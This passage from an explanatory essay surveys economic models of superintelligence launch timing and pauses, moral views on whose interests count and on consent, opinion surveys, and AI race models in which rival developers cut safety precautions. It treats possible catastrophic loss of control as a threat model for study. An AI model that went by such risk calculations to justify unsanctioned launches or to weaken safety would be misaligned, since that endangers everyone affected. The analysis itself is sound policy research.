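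Suppose the risk is 50 percent on the day AGI becomes available. It falls to 35 percent after 3.6 months and 26 percent after 1.3 years, but then takes another five years to reach 20 percent. The best pause is 1.3 years, which ends when safety progress slows. The faster the progress, the lower the risk must be before launching is better than waiting, because each extra month of waiting reduces the risk more. Leaving risk aversion aside, this threshold is about 12 percent while the risk is falling by 25 percent a year, and 37 percent once progress slows to 5 percent. Launching at a risk of 26 percent therefore becomes worthwhile only when the year of fast progress ends. Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, the best pause from a starting risk of 50 percent ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years.

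Bostrom also lets the planner bring AGI forward. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. For starting risks of 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Five years of work on weaker systems would remove 23 percent of the risk, while 1.3 years of work on AGI would remove 48 percent. At a starting risk of 80 percent, it is better to keep the five years and then pause for another 2.2 years. Bostrom's overall advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then be slow to deploy it.

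The advice to hurry depends on the pause taking place. Bostrom's formulas, without risk aversion, give these results for the same scenario and a starting risk of 50 percent:

| Plan | Years until launch | Catastrophe probability | Value in discounted, quality-adjusted years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the five years, then pause | 1.3 | 26% | 46.0 |
| Skip the five years, no pause | 0 | 50% | 32.6 |
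| Normal speed, then pause | 6.3 | 20% | 42.1 |
| Normal speed, no pause | 5 | 39% | 34.7 |

If nobody pauses, hurrying is the worst of the four plans. If a pause is equally likely at either speed, hurrying is better than normal speed only when that chance is above about 35 percent. Hurrying could provoke rivals and make a pause harder. If developers at normal speed had an 80 percent chance of pausing, those who hurried would need a chance of at least 60 percent to do as well.

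The calculation also favors fast development by assuming that safety work in the months after AGI arrives is equally productive whether researchers have had five years to prepare or none. Under this assumption, fast development loses only the gradual safety progress that researchers would have made in the skipped years. If they need those years to build tests and tools for the finished system, the loss is greater.

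Safety tests could replace a fixed pause with a decision based on evidence. In Bostrom's version, a system with a 95 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 95 percent of the time, and a system with a 10 percent chance fails 10 percent of the time. Repeated tests soon identify a very dangerous system, but they barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because the planner launches early when the results are good. Bostrom notes that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

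### State risk and step risk

Results from other economic models differ on whether going faster makes humanity safer, and the difference partly concerns the type of danger. State risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts, like the yearly chance of nuclear war. Step risk comes from making an advance, however long it takes.

Suppose humanity faces a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year until it has made ten technological advances. If the advances take a century, this state risk totals 18 percent. If they take 50 years, it totals 9.5 percent. Now suppose that each advance also has a 1 percent step risk, which doubles if people have half as long to prepare. The total risk is then about 26 percent at either speed, because the extra step risk offsets the reduction in state risk.

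Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the danger of launching a superintelligence against the protection it could give from bioweapons, nuclear weapons and hostile AI systems. In the model, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly risk from everything else. If that background risk is s and safety work reduces the launch risk at a constant rate k, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to s / (s + k). This is nearly the same formula as Bostrom's, but the harm from delay is the danger to humanity rather than the deaths of individuals.

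The change makes the waits much longer. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and safety work that removes 10 percent of the launch risk annually, the threshold is 0.9 percent. A planner who starts at a launch risk of 20 percent would wait 29 years, compared with 8 months in Bostrom's basic model. Starting at 50 percent, the planner would wait 38 years. If the background risk is 1 percent a year, those waits fall to 8 and 17 years. The argument for launching early to protect humanity therefore holds only if the background risk is high or safety work is very slow.

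Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the idea that humanity is in a "time of perils", during which it will either become secure or perish. They analyse state risk first and add step risk later. In an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's argument, as Bostrom summarises it, society is advanced enough to build extremely dangerous technology but not yet rich enough to spend much on protecting itself. As in Jones's model, richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Growth can therefore end the dangerous period sooner and raise the chance of long-run survival, even if it adds danger at first.

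This argument is strongest for dangers that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. It does less to justify racing to build AI, where faster progress may cause the danger. For the argument to apply to AI, growth would have to make society willing to pay for safety, and give it time to do so, before the most dangerous systems arrive.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity in many industries but might turn out to be harmful, and society learns about the harm only over time. They find that gradual adoption is best. If the damage would grow in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the potential damage is greater.

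Bostrom's basic models treat the launch as a single event, so they leave out gradual adoption. He acknowledges that real deployment may happen in many smaller steps and expects his main points to carry over. Whether they do depends on what kind of failure comes first. If an AI system causes limited damage in one industry, companies elsewhere can hold back and governments can respond. But if the first serious failure is a permanent loss of control, people would learn nothing from slow adoption in time to prevent it, and only testing before the launch would help.

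### Whether waiting makes AI safer

In Bostrom's basic model, the risk falls every year regardless of what researchers do. A planner who is unsure of this has more reason to launch early. Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent and the planner commits to the 9.4-year wait. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, the wait adds about 210 years to expected life. If safety work achieves nothing, the wait subtracts about 138 years. The commitment is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of progress is above 40 percent. A planner who could see early that safety work was failing would lose less by launching sooner, but the launch would still carry a 50 percent risk.

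A pause could increase the danger. Bostrom worries that chips and algorithms would keep improving while developers held back, so AI would advance suddenly once the pause ended. Society would also have had less experience with weaker systems. An early pause that seemed pointless might make people unwilling to accept another one when it mattered.

One forum commenter replied that many of these problems are those of a failed pause. A successful one would also stop chips and algorithms from improving, and would last until people agreed it was safe to continue. On this view, the danger of a jump is a reason to broaden a pause rather than avoid one. But a broader pause is harder to negotiate and enforce.

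### Whether longer lives follow quickly

In Bostrom's formulas, the death rate falls to its new level on the day of a successful launch. A superintelligence might speed up clinical trials and the spread of new treatments, but the formulas include no time for either.

A delay between launch and the fall in deaths matters little if people value all years equally, since 20 years is short compared with 1,400. It matters a great deal with a 3 percent discount rate and no other improvement in life. A 20-year delay would then lower the break-even risk for launching now or never from 44 percent to 21 percent. If safety work removed 10 percent of the risk a year, a planner who started at 50 percent risk would wait 18.5 years instead of 11.3.

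The gain might also be smaller than Bostrom assumes. If superintelligence raised remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the undiscounted launch threshold would fall from 18.6 percent to 6.4 percent. The best wait would be nearly 11 years if the risk started at 20 percent and 19.5 years if it started at 50 percent. This gain would still justify a 33 percent risk if the only choice were between launching now and never launching, but it favours a long delay if waiting is possible.

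Medicine could also lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case where the ordinary death rate falls to 1/1,400 once AGI is available but before launch. In the first scenario of his multiphase model, with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if the discount rate is 1.5 percent instead of 3. Even if the treatments were still a few years away, people confident that they would arrive could already expect to live longer and would have less reason to hurry.

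Commenters objected that the paper never estimates how likely progress in ageing research is, although it could change the answer considerably. Some also proposed cryonics, which means freezing bodies or brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that advances in either field would favour a later launch, but replied that very few people choose cryonics and that ageing research has moved slowly so far. AI short of superintelligence might speed up ageing research, which he takes as another reason to place any pause as late as possible.

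### Whether anyone can carry out the pause

In the models, one planner fully controls the launch date, but Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has such control in reality. Developers and governments want different things, and an attempt to reach the ideal date could produce a worse one. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less cautious countries or into secret military projects. Safety rules might turn into paperwork that doesn't reduce the real danger. Enforcing a ban might require a powerful control apparatus, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

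How much these dangers matter depends on who pauses. A government moratorium can last longer than a voluntary one, but an exemption for national security would favour military projects. An international ban with inspections would close that loophole, but if it lasted longer than needed, development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom sees more promise in limited agreements. For example, if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle.

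Bostrom thinks the most attractive way to pause is for the leading developer to use part of its lead for safety work. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But in early 2026 he thought it was unclear who was ahead, and he estimated any lead at a few months.

The value of such a short lead depends on when the developer uses it. If safety work reduced risk by a constant 10 percent a year, six months of it would lower a 50 percent risk only to 47 percent. In the multiphase model, the same six months right after AGI arrives would lower the risk to 33 percent. A developer that had no lead, or had already used it to reach AGI sooner, would need another way to get six months for safety work.

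## Whose interests count and who agrees to the risk

In Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence, the value of each launch date depends only on its effects on people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, people who might exist in the future also count, so the loss from human extinction includes everyone who would have lived later. Switching from one view to the other can move the best launch date by decades, even if the estimates of danger stay the same.

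### Counting future people

Bostrom set out the impersonal argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), more than twenty years before his paper on timing. He asked what humanity would lose by taking longer to settle other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, humanity would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

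Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though the argument seems to favor the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For example, if humanity could use these resources for a billion years, each year of delay would lose a billionth of the total. One percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of a hundredth of the total, the same as 10 million years of delay.

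The two views give very different answers to the same launch problem. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year:

| Who counts | Cost of a year's delay | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 2.5% of them die | 18.6% | 8 months |
| All future people, other dangers present | 0.1% chance of extinction from another cause | 0.9% | 29 years |
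| All future people, no other dangers | A billionth of the future | About 1 in 100 million | 160 years |

The first row uses Bostrom's basic model, and the second Binder's model of deployment risk. The third applies the billion-year assumption and should not be taken literally, since safety work is unlikely to keep removing a tenth of the risk every year for 160 years. If only living people count, their deaths from disease and old age could be enough to justify hurrying, but those deaths barely matter to the total if all future people count. The main reason to hurry is then that something else might destroy humanity first.

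*Astronomical Waste* also has a short section on person-affecting views. Bostrom argued that if nobody alive today will live to see other stars settled, extinction would cut about 40 years from each living person's life, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. If new medicine might keep some of them alive that long, they have much more to lose from extinction, and also more to lose from delay, because they could die before the medicine arrives. He concluded that someone with a person-affecting view has to balance speed against safety, but he did not calculate the balance.

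The 2026 paper does this calculation only from a person-affecting view. In a preface to the forum version, Bostrom explains that he had planned to cover the impersonal view too, but set it aside to keep the text from growing even longer, and might never write that analysis. In the comments, he says that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct or endorse it overall. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, and that a complicated moral question is easier to study one part at a time.

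Häggström does not accept this defence. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which half of the analysis to publish first, because policymakers may act on it before the other half exists. The reply that these are only the results of one assumption is reasonable for the mathematics but less convincing for the paper's general statements. For example, Bostrom claims that superintelligence is like surgery, not Russian roulette, without repeating the assumption.

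### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs even among living people. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable people. The old and the sick may not survive a delay. People with hard lives have less to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain if all goes well.

Putting different life expectancies into his basic formula, with safety work again removing a tenth of the risk each year, shows how large the disagreement could be:

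| Expected years left without superintelligence | Launch threshold | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 2 | 82% | none |

A planner who adds up everyone's expected years would choose a date between these. A prioritarian planner, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, would choose an earlier one. Suppose half the population has 10 years left and the other half has 60. If everyone counts equally, launching at once is best when the risk is below 35 percent. If the planner gives the first group double weight, the limit rises to 40 percent.

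Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though they are younger, because their lifespans are shorter. Someone expected to live 10 more years has only about a 14 percent chance of surviving a 20-year wait for treatments, while the AI's launch would endanger everyone at the same time. Bostrom's argument also depends on the new medicine reaching poor countries. He notes that the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but leaves that question outside the paper.

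The effect of giving priority to the worst off also depends on who the worst off are. The old get extra weight if the worst off are the people with the fewest years remaining, and the young do if they are the people who have lived the fewest years so far. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and the only available dose of a therapy would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom rejects the second measure because he finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. He prefers to compare total lifespans, which would give the two equal claims.

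The strongest challenge comes from what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond that age adds little. On this view, a successful launch would be worth less, the young would have the most to lose because they have not yet had their 70 years, and the best launch date would be significantly later. He replies that long life looks unattractive now because old age brings illness, pain and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to remove.

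He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have. But it may also be evidence against an early launch, since a patient who refuses to trade more than a month for excellent health might also refuse to gamble the whole year.

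### When the average rises and most people die

A gamble can raise average life expectancy even if it kills most people. One commenter on the forum version of the paper proposed a lottery that kills 97 percent of humanity for certain and lets the other 3 percent live another 1,400 years. People would then live another 42 years on average, compared with 40 without the lottery. Bostrom's simplest model gives this lottery the same value as a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. He accepts the equivalence in a footnote, where he allows the probability of catastrophe to represent the expected share of the population that dies.

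The commenter thought almost everyone would find the lottery monstrous, and argued that the launch is worse because some people survive the lottery and can have children, whereas a failed launch kills everyone. The objection also applies to Bostrom's more cautious models. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes 5 percent of it a year, the best time to launch under his basic timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32 percent. By the model's measure, launching then is as good as killing 32 percent of people to give the rest very long lives.

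Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. He also replied that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some people think is bad in itself. Both replies rely on moral considerations that the models leave out, so they defend him against the charge of approving the lottery but don't show that life expectancy is a sufficient guide. The first reply is also weaker for a launch than for technical progress in general, because a developer who launches a system with a known 32 percent risk is doing more than allowing technology to advance.

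### Children and the survival of humanity

People care about more than their own remaining years. A commenter on Bostrom's forum post objected that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they can understand. The paper covers the first wish. A grandparent might accept a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but the grandchild might want an earlier one for the grandparent's sake, and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. He acknowledges that the wish for humanity to continue belongs to the analysis he postponed. He also suggests that AI could help people understand their world by explaining things better.

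Häggström objects that this kind of cancelling works only among people who already exist. He cares about future generations, who cannot care about him in return. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in the models. He expects most would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would refuse even 1 percent. He offers no data for this.

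The forum debate centered on how strongly people care about humanity's survival, which is partly an empirical question. One side pointed out that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste over centuries. It also proposed a test case in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death. On a strict person-affecting view, there is little wrong with this, yet almost any politician would call it a disaster.

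The other side, which included Bostrom, replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. A commenter added that birth rates are falling, and cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in plain terms did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. The evidence fits the view that people give future generations some weight, but much less than they give themselves.

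Even a moderate weight on humanity's survival would change the launch date considerably. Suppose each living person valued humanity's survival as much as another 1,400 years of their own life. Adding this to Bostrom's basic formula would lower the risk below which a planner would launch at once from 18.6 percent to about 10 percent. If people valued humanity's survival ten times as much, the limit would be about 2 percent.

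### Consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who is stuck at an opening drawbridge and asks the family in the back whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. Unlike the driver, the companies developing AI have not asked the people they put at risk.

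In medicine, a patient must agree to a risky treatment and can refuse it. Häggström thinks we cannot simply apply this rule to AI. If every person on Earth had a veto, nobody could carry out any project that affects many people, and much of the progress that made societies rich would have been impossible. But if a majority decides, some people face the danger without agreeing to it. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who would not call that informed consent.

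Häggström concludes that developers still need collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. In his later criticism of Bostrom, he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised a declaration with a similar condition. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

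Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. When a forum commenter complained that the paper's surgery comparison left out the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that the patient makes the final decision and that an analysis of the odds can help them make it. He sees who should choose as a separate question from which choice serves people's interests.

That answer works for real surgery because each patient decides only for themselves, but a launch affects everyone. At a risk of 30 percent, the people in the table above with 10 years left would want to launch immediately, while those with 60 years left would want to wait about eight more years. No launch date suits both groups, so some people must bear a risk against their interests, and a calculation of the average cannot show that they ought to accept it.

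Accepting the risk of one release does not mean accepting the risk of the next. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest extinction risk they would accept from continued AI development, and he put his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The limit therefore has to cover the whole course of development across all developers.

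### Decision-makers who protect themselves

The planners discussed so far weigh the interests of everyone, or at least everyone alive. A government or company leader may care mainly about their own survival. In Binder's model of deployment risk, this changes the choice even without a rival developer.

The greater the yearly danger that superintelligence would remove, the higher the launch risk worth accepting. For humanity, that danger is the yearly chance of extinction. A government concerned with its own survival would use the yearly chance of its own destruction, which is higher because a war could destroy one country and leave the rest of humanity alive. If that chance is 1 percent a year and safety work removes a tenth of the launch risk each year, the government would launch once the risk fell to 8.7 percent. A planner acting for humanity, with an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year,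 would wait until the launch risk fell to 0.9 percent. A person who has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, and who cares about nothing else, would launch at about 19 percent.

These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that anyone who tries to build superintelligence either succeeds or loses little by failing. Another is that a successful launch ends all the other dangers, and that every success is equally good, so good that nothing before the launch matters in comparison. The results also assume that the background danger stays constant while the launch risk falls at a steady rate, and that no outcome is worse than extinction. A government that doubted whether superintelligence would protect it from war would have less reason to gamble.

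Binder also concludes that publishing a safety technique can increase the danger. Suppose the technique cuts the launch risk from 12 to 6 percent. The self-interested government now wants to launch, although humanity would do better to wait. But if safety had improved steadily without the technique, that government would have launched about three years later, at a risk of 8.7 percent. The technique therefore does harm only if something such as a treaty or a change of government would have prevented the later launch.

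Under Bostrom's distributional argument, a rich and healthy company head should, out of self-interest, want to wait longer before a launch than the average person would, because their life is already good and likely to last. He also notes that people who take part in a successful launch may gain unusual profits and glory, which can make an early launch attractive to someone who would otherwise prefer to wait.

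### What people say they want

Most recent surveys find that Americans want AI companies to go slower. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 American adults from 30 July to 4 August 2025. The question described a proposal by some experts to temporarily pause development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. The proposal was favoured by 67 percent and opposed by 16 percent, while 17 percent were unsure, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. The question mentioned the experts who want a pause but not the medical or economic gains that a pause might postpone, which probably raised support somewhat.

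The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. AiNews reports in *Coalition Calls for Ban on Superintelligent AI Development Amid Safety Fears* that 73 percent favoured slow, heavily regulated development, only 5 percent wanted it fast and unregulated, and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. The institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), instead describes the majority as opposing the development of human-level AI until developers can prove it safe and controllable. Someone could support that condition without wanting all work to stop today. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so the exact wording matters more than usual.

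Voters do not seem to want a permanent ban. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, a majority of whom preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no restrictions. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49 percent of American respondents already thought AI development was too fast, while 30 percent thought the pace was fine and 2.5 percent thought it was too slow.

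Many people expect both benefits and harm from AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4 percent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person, and 34.9 percent that it will make life worse. Harmful unintended outcomes were expected by 69.5 percent, and valuable ones by 51.7 percent. These answers don't show how much expected harm people would tolerate for the benefits.

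A poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) comes a little closer to measuring whether people would accept risk in exchange for medical benefits. Most Americans said they would still want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. The pollsters interpret this as a lack of trust. But someone could insist on a second opinion on their own scan and still accept some risk to society for the sake of a cure.

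Surveys of AI researchers have mostly measured how much danger the researchers expect. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That paper also reports that the audience at a Harvard University discussion of the subject gave a mean of 50.5 percent before it began, but these people had chosen to attend. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning knew little about the core ideas of AI safety.

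A researcher's forecast of the risk doesn't show how much risk they would accept. One who expects a 5 percent risk and shares Aaronson's 2 percent limit would want development to halt, while another with the same forecast might think the gamble worthwhile. No survey found so far from 2025 or 2026 measures what pace AI researchers would prefer.

No survey found so far asks the public what chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for a longer life or a higher income. To measure this, a survey would name the benefit, for example 20 more years of healthy life, and then vary the risk until each respondent switched from accepting to refusing. It would also have to specify whether people could get the same benefit later at a lower risk, because the models' results differ greatly when waiting is possible.

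Support for a pause doesn't show how much risk people would accept. Someone who followed Bostrom's basic model from a starting risk of 50 percent would support a pause of more than nine years and then accept an 18.6 percent chance of catastrophe. A pollster could get the same answer from a person who would never accept more than 1 percent.

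## How a prize for finishing first reduces safety

The planners in the earlier models have no rivals, so they can wait for safer AI without losing the prize. A developer in a race may lose it to a rival by waiting. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety such a developer would give up to win, and later researchers have extended the model.

### The leader's choice

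Each developer in the model has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner launches its AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s.

A developer values its own success at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, its "enmity", is how much it loses if a rival succeeds instead. The developer doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe if e is 1.

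A company that cares only about profit has high enmity if second place earns little, even if it doesn't dislike its rivals. Enmity also depends on how bad a developer thinks a catastrophe would be. Suppose a developer rates its own success at 100 and a rival's at 90. Its enmity, e, is 0.1 if it rates a catastrophe at 0, but only 0.01 if it rates one at −900.

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by 0.2 and starts with a safety level of 0.6, and e is 0.5. The laggard can win by setting its own safety just below 0.4, which gives it about a 40 percent chance of success, for an expected value of about 0.4. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60 percent chance of a success that the laggard values at 0.5, for an expected value of 0.3. So the laggard cuts its precautions and overtakes the leader. The leader then cuts its own to get back in front, and the two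 keep undercutting each other.

They stop cutting safety when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.4. To win at that point, the laggard would have to lower its own safety to just below 0.2, which is worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so the laggard no longer gains anything by overtaking.

The same comparison works for any lead. If the leader is ahead by d, the laggard has to set its safety below s − d to win. It gains by doing so if

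s − d > (1 − e) × s

which is the same as s > d/e. The leader's safety is therefore d/e, its lead divided by enmity, with a maximum of 1. This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. At e = 1, the lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of only 0.2, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 60 to 80 percent.

When e = 0.5, the laggard keeps its safety at 0.2, which makes its score equal to the leader's. The leader would like to be more careful, but it would lose if it took any further precautions.

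If two developers are equally capable, the lead is zero, so the formula predicts that they take no precautions, even if e is only 0.01. This is because the smallest difference in score decides the race.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also study races in which developers know less. Each developer gets a random capability between 0 and μ. When μ is larger, capability matters more in the race and a developer gains less by cutting precautions.

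If no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n developers choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its expected payoff falls by 0.01. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en), so safety falls as enmity e rises and as more developers join.

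Their formulas for all three cases give these catastrophe probabilities when μ is 2:

| Developers and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when developers know each other's capabilities. A developer that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak developer wins only if all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are known, the winner takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than every developer being weak.

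There are exceptions. With two developers and μ and e both at 0.5, sharing all the information lowers the probability of catastrophe from 78 to 67 percent. Adding developers can also make a race safer if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the probability of catastrophe is 2.1 percent with two developers and 0.5 percent with five, because the most capable of five developers rarely has low capability.

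In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the first column, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Companies that release their models and publish test scores are closer to the last column. Keeping capabilities secret might make some races less dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They are more confident that reducing enmity would help, for example by sharing discoveries or merging projects, which also leaves fewer developers in the race.

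### When luck plays a part

Real research involves luck, and the better project sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add this to the model. A developer whose score is ahead by some amount wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × amount))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the higher score always wins.

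For two equally capable developers that know they are equal, the safety level is easy to work out. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises a developer's chance of winning by 0.01 × m/4, and winning is worth e × s more than losing. The cut costs 0.01 in the half of cases where the developer would have won anyway. These balance at s = 2/(me), again with a maximum of 1. At e = 0.9, the results are:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 ahead | Safety level of two equal developers |
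|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 |

Equal rivals give up all precautions only when luck cannot affect who wins. If luck matters enough, they take full precautions even though each badly wants to win.

The effect of information also depends on luck, because developers that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure, or that they are close and cut corners. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where e is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, shared information makes the race more dangerous than private information only if m is above 6. Below that, closely matched developers gain too little from cutting corners to cut many, while a weak developer keeps taking risks if it can't see how capable its rival is.

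Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology extends an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search widely for an approach that works. By that reasoning, a race to add computing power to known methods would be more dangerous than a race that depends on an unpredictable discovery.

The main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of how to build one. Spending rose steeply, and the project went ahead with its first test in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by 1942, which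 would have raised the stakes regardless of how much was known about building a bomb.

A second example concerns mistaken beliefs. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rapidly built more missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. In the model, too, a developer that believes it is weak takes larger risks, even if the belief is false. The paper uses two well-chosen cases to illustrate a mechanism, but they can't show how often it operates.

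So far only the winner's precautions have affected safety, but a losing developer also trains and tests dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions count for more. If they count for as much as the winner's, e is 0.9 and nobody knows any developer's capability, a safety level of 0.8 falls to 0.44. Half the effect of a developer's precautions then protects a rival's victory, which is worth only 0.1 to the developer. Losses that all developers share have a similar effect, even when there is no single finish line.

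### A frustrated laggard

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a larger lead is never more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different answer by letting knowledge grow during the race. In its model, two states learn about a technology step by step. At each step, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without danger.

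A state that is behind may not want to wait that long. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys what it has now, it has a 39 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise it fails harmlessly. On the same scale of payoffs as before, deploying now is worthwhile if e is above 0.22. If the chance of winning were 4 percent and the chance of catastrophe were unchanged, e would have to be above 0.73.

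A lagging state that badly wants to win can become more careful as it catches up, because better knowledge lets it build an equally powerful system at a lower risk of catastrophe, say 1 percent instead of 11. The most dangerous rival is therefore one that badly wants to win, is behind, and still has a fair chance if it skimps on safety. Its recklessness can also make the leader hurry, since the leader can prevent the laggard from causing a catastrophe by winning first. If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the danger rises only when it catches up.

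The two models differ because the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model can deploy first and win, while in *Racing to the Precipice* the leader always wins if everyone knows every team's capability. Letting the laggard win seems more realistic for AI, but it makes it hard to say whether a government should want a rival to fall further behind. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may be a better policy than managing the gap between rivals, because lower enmity never increases the danger in their model.

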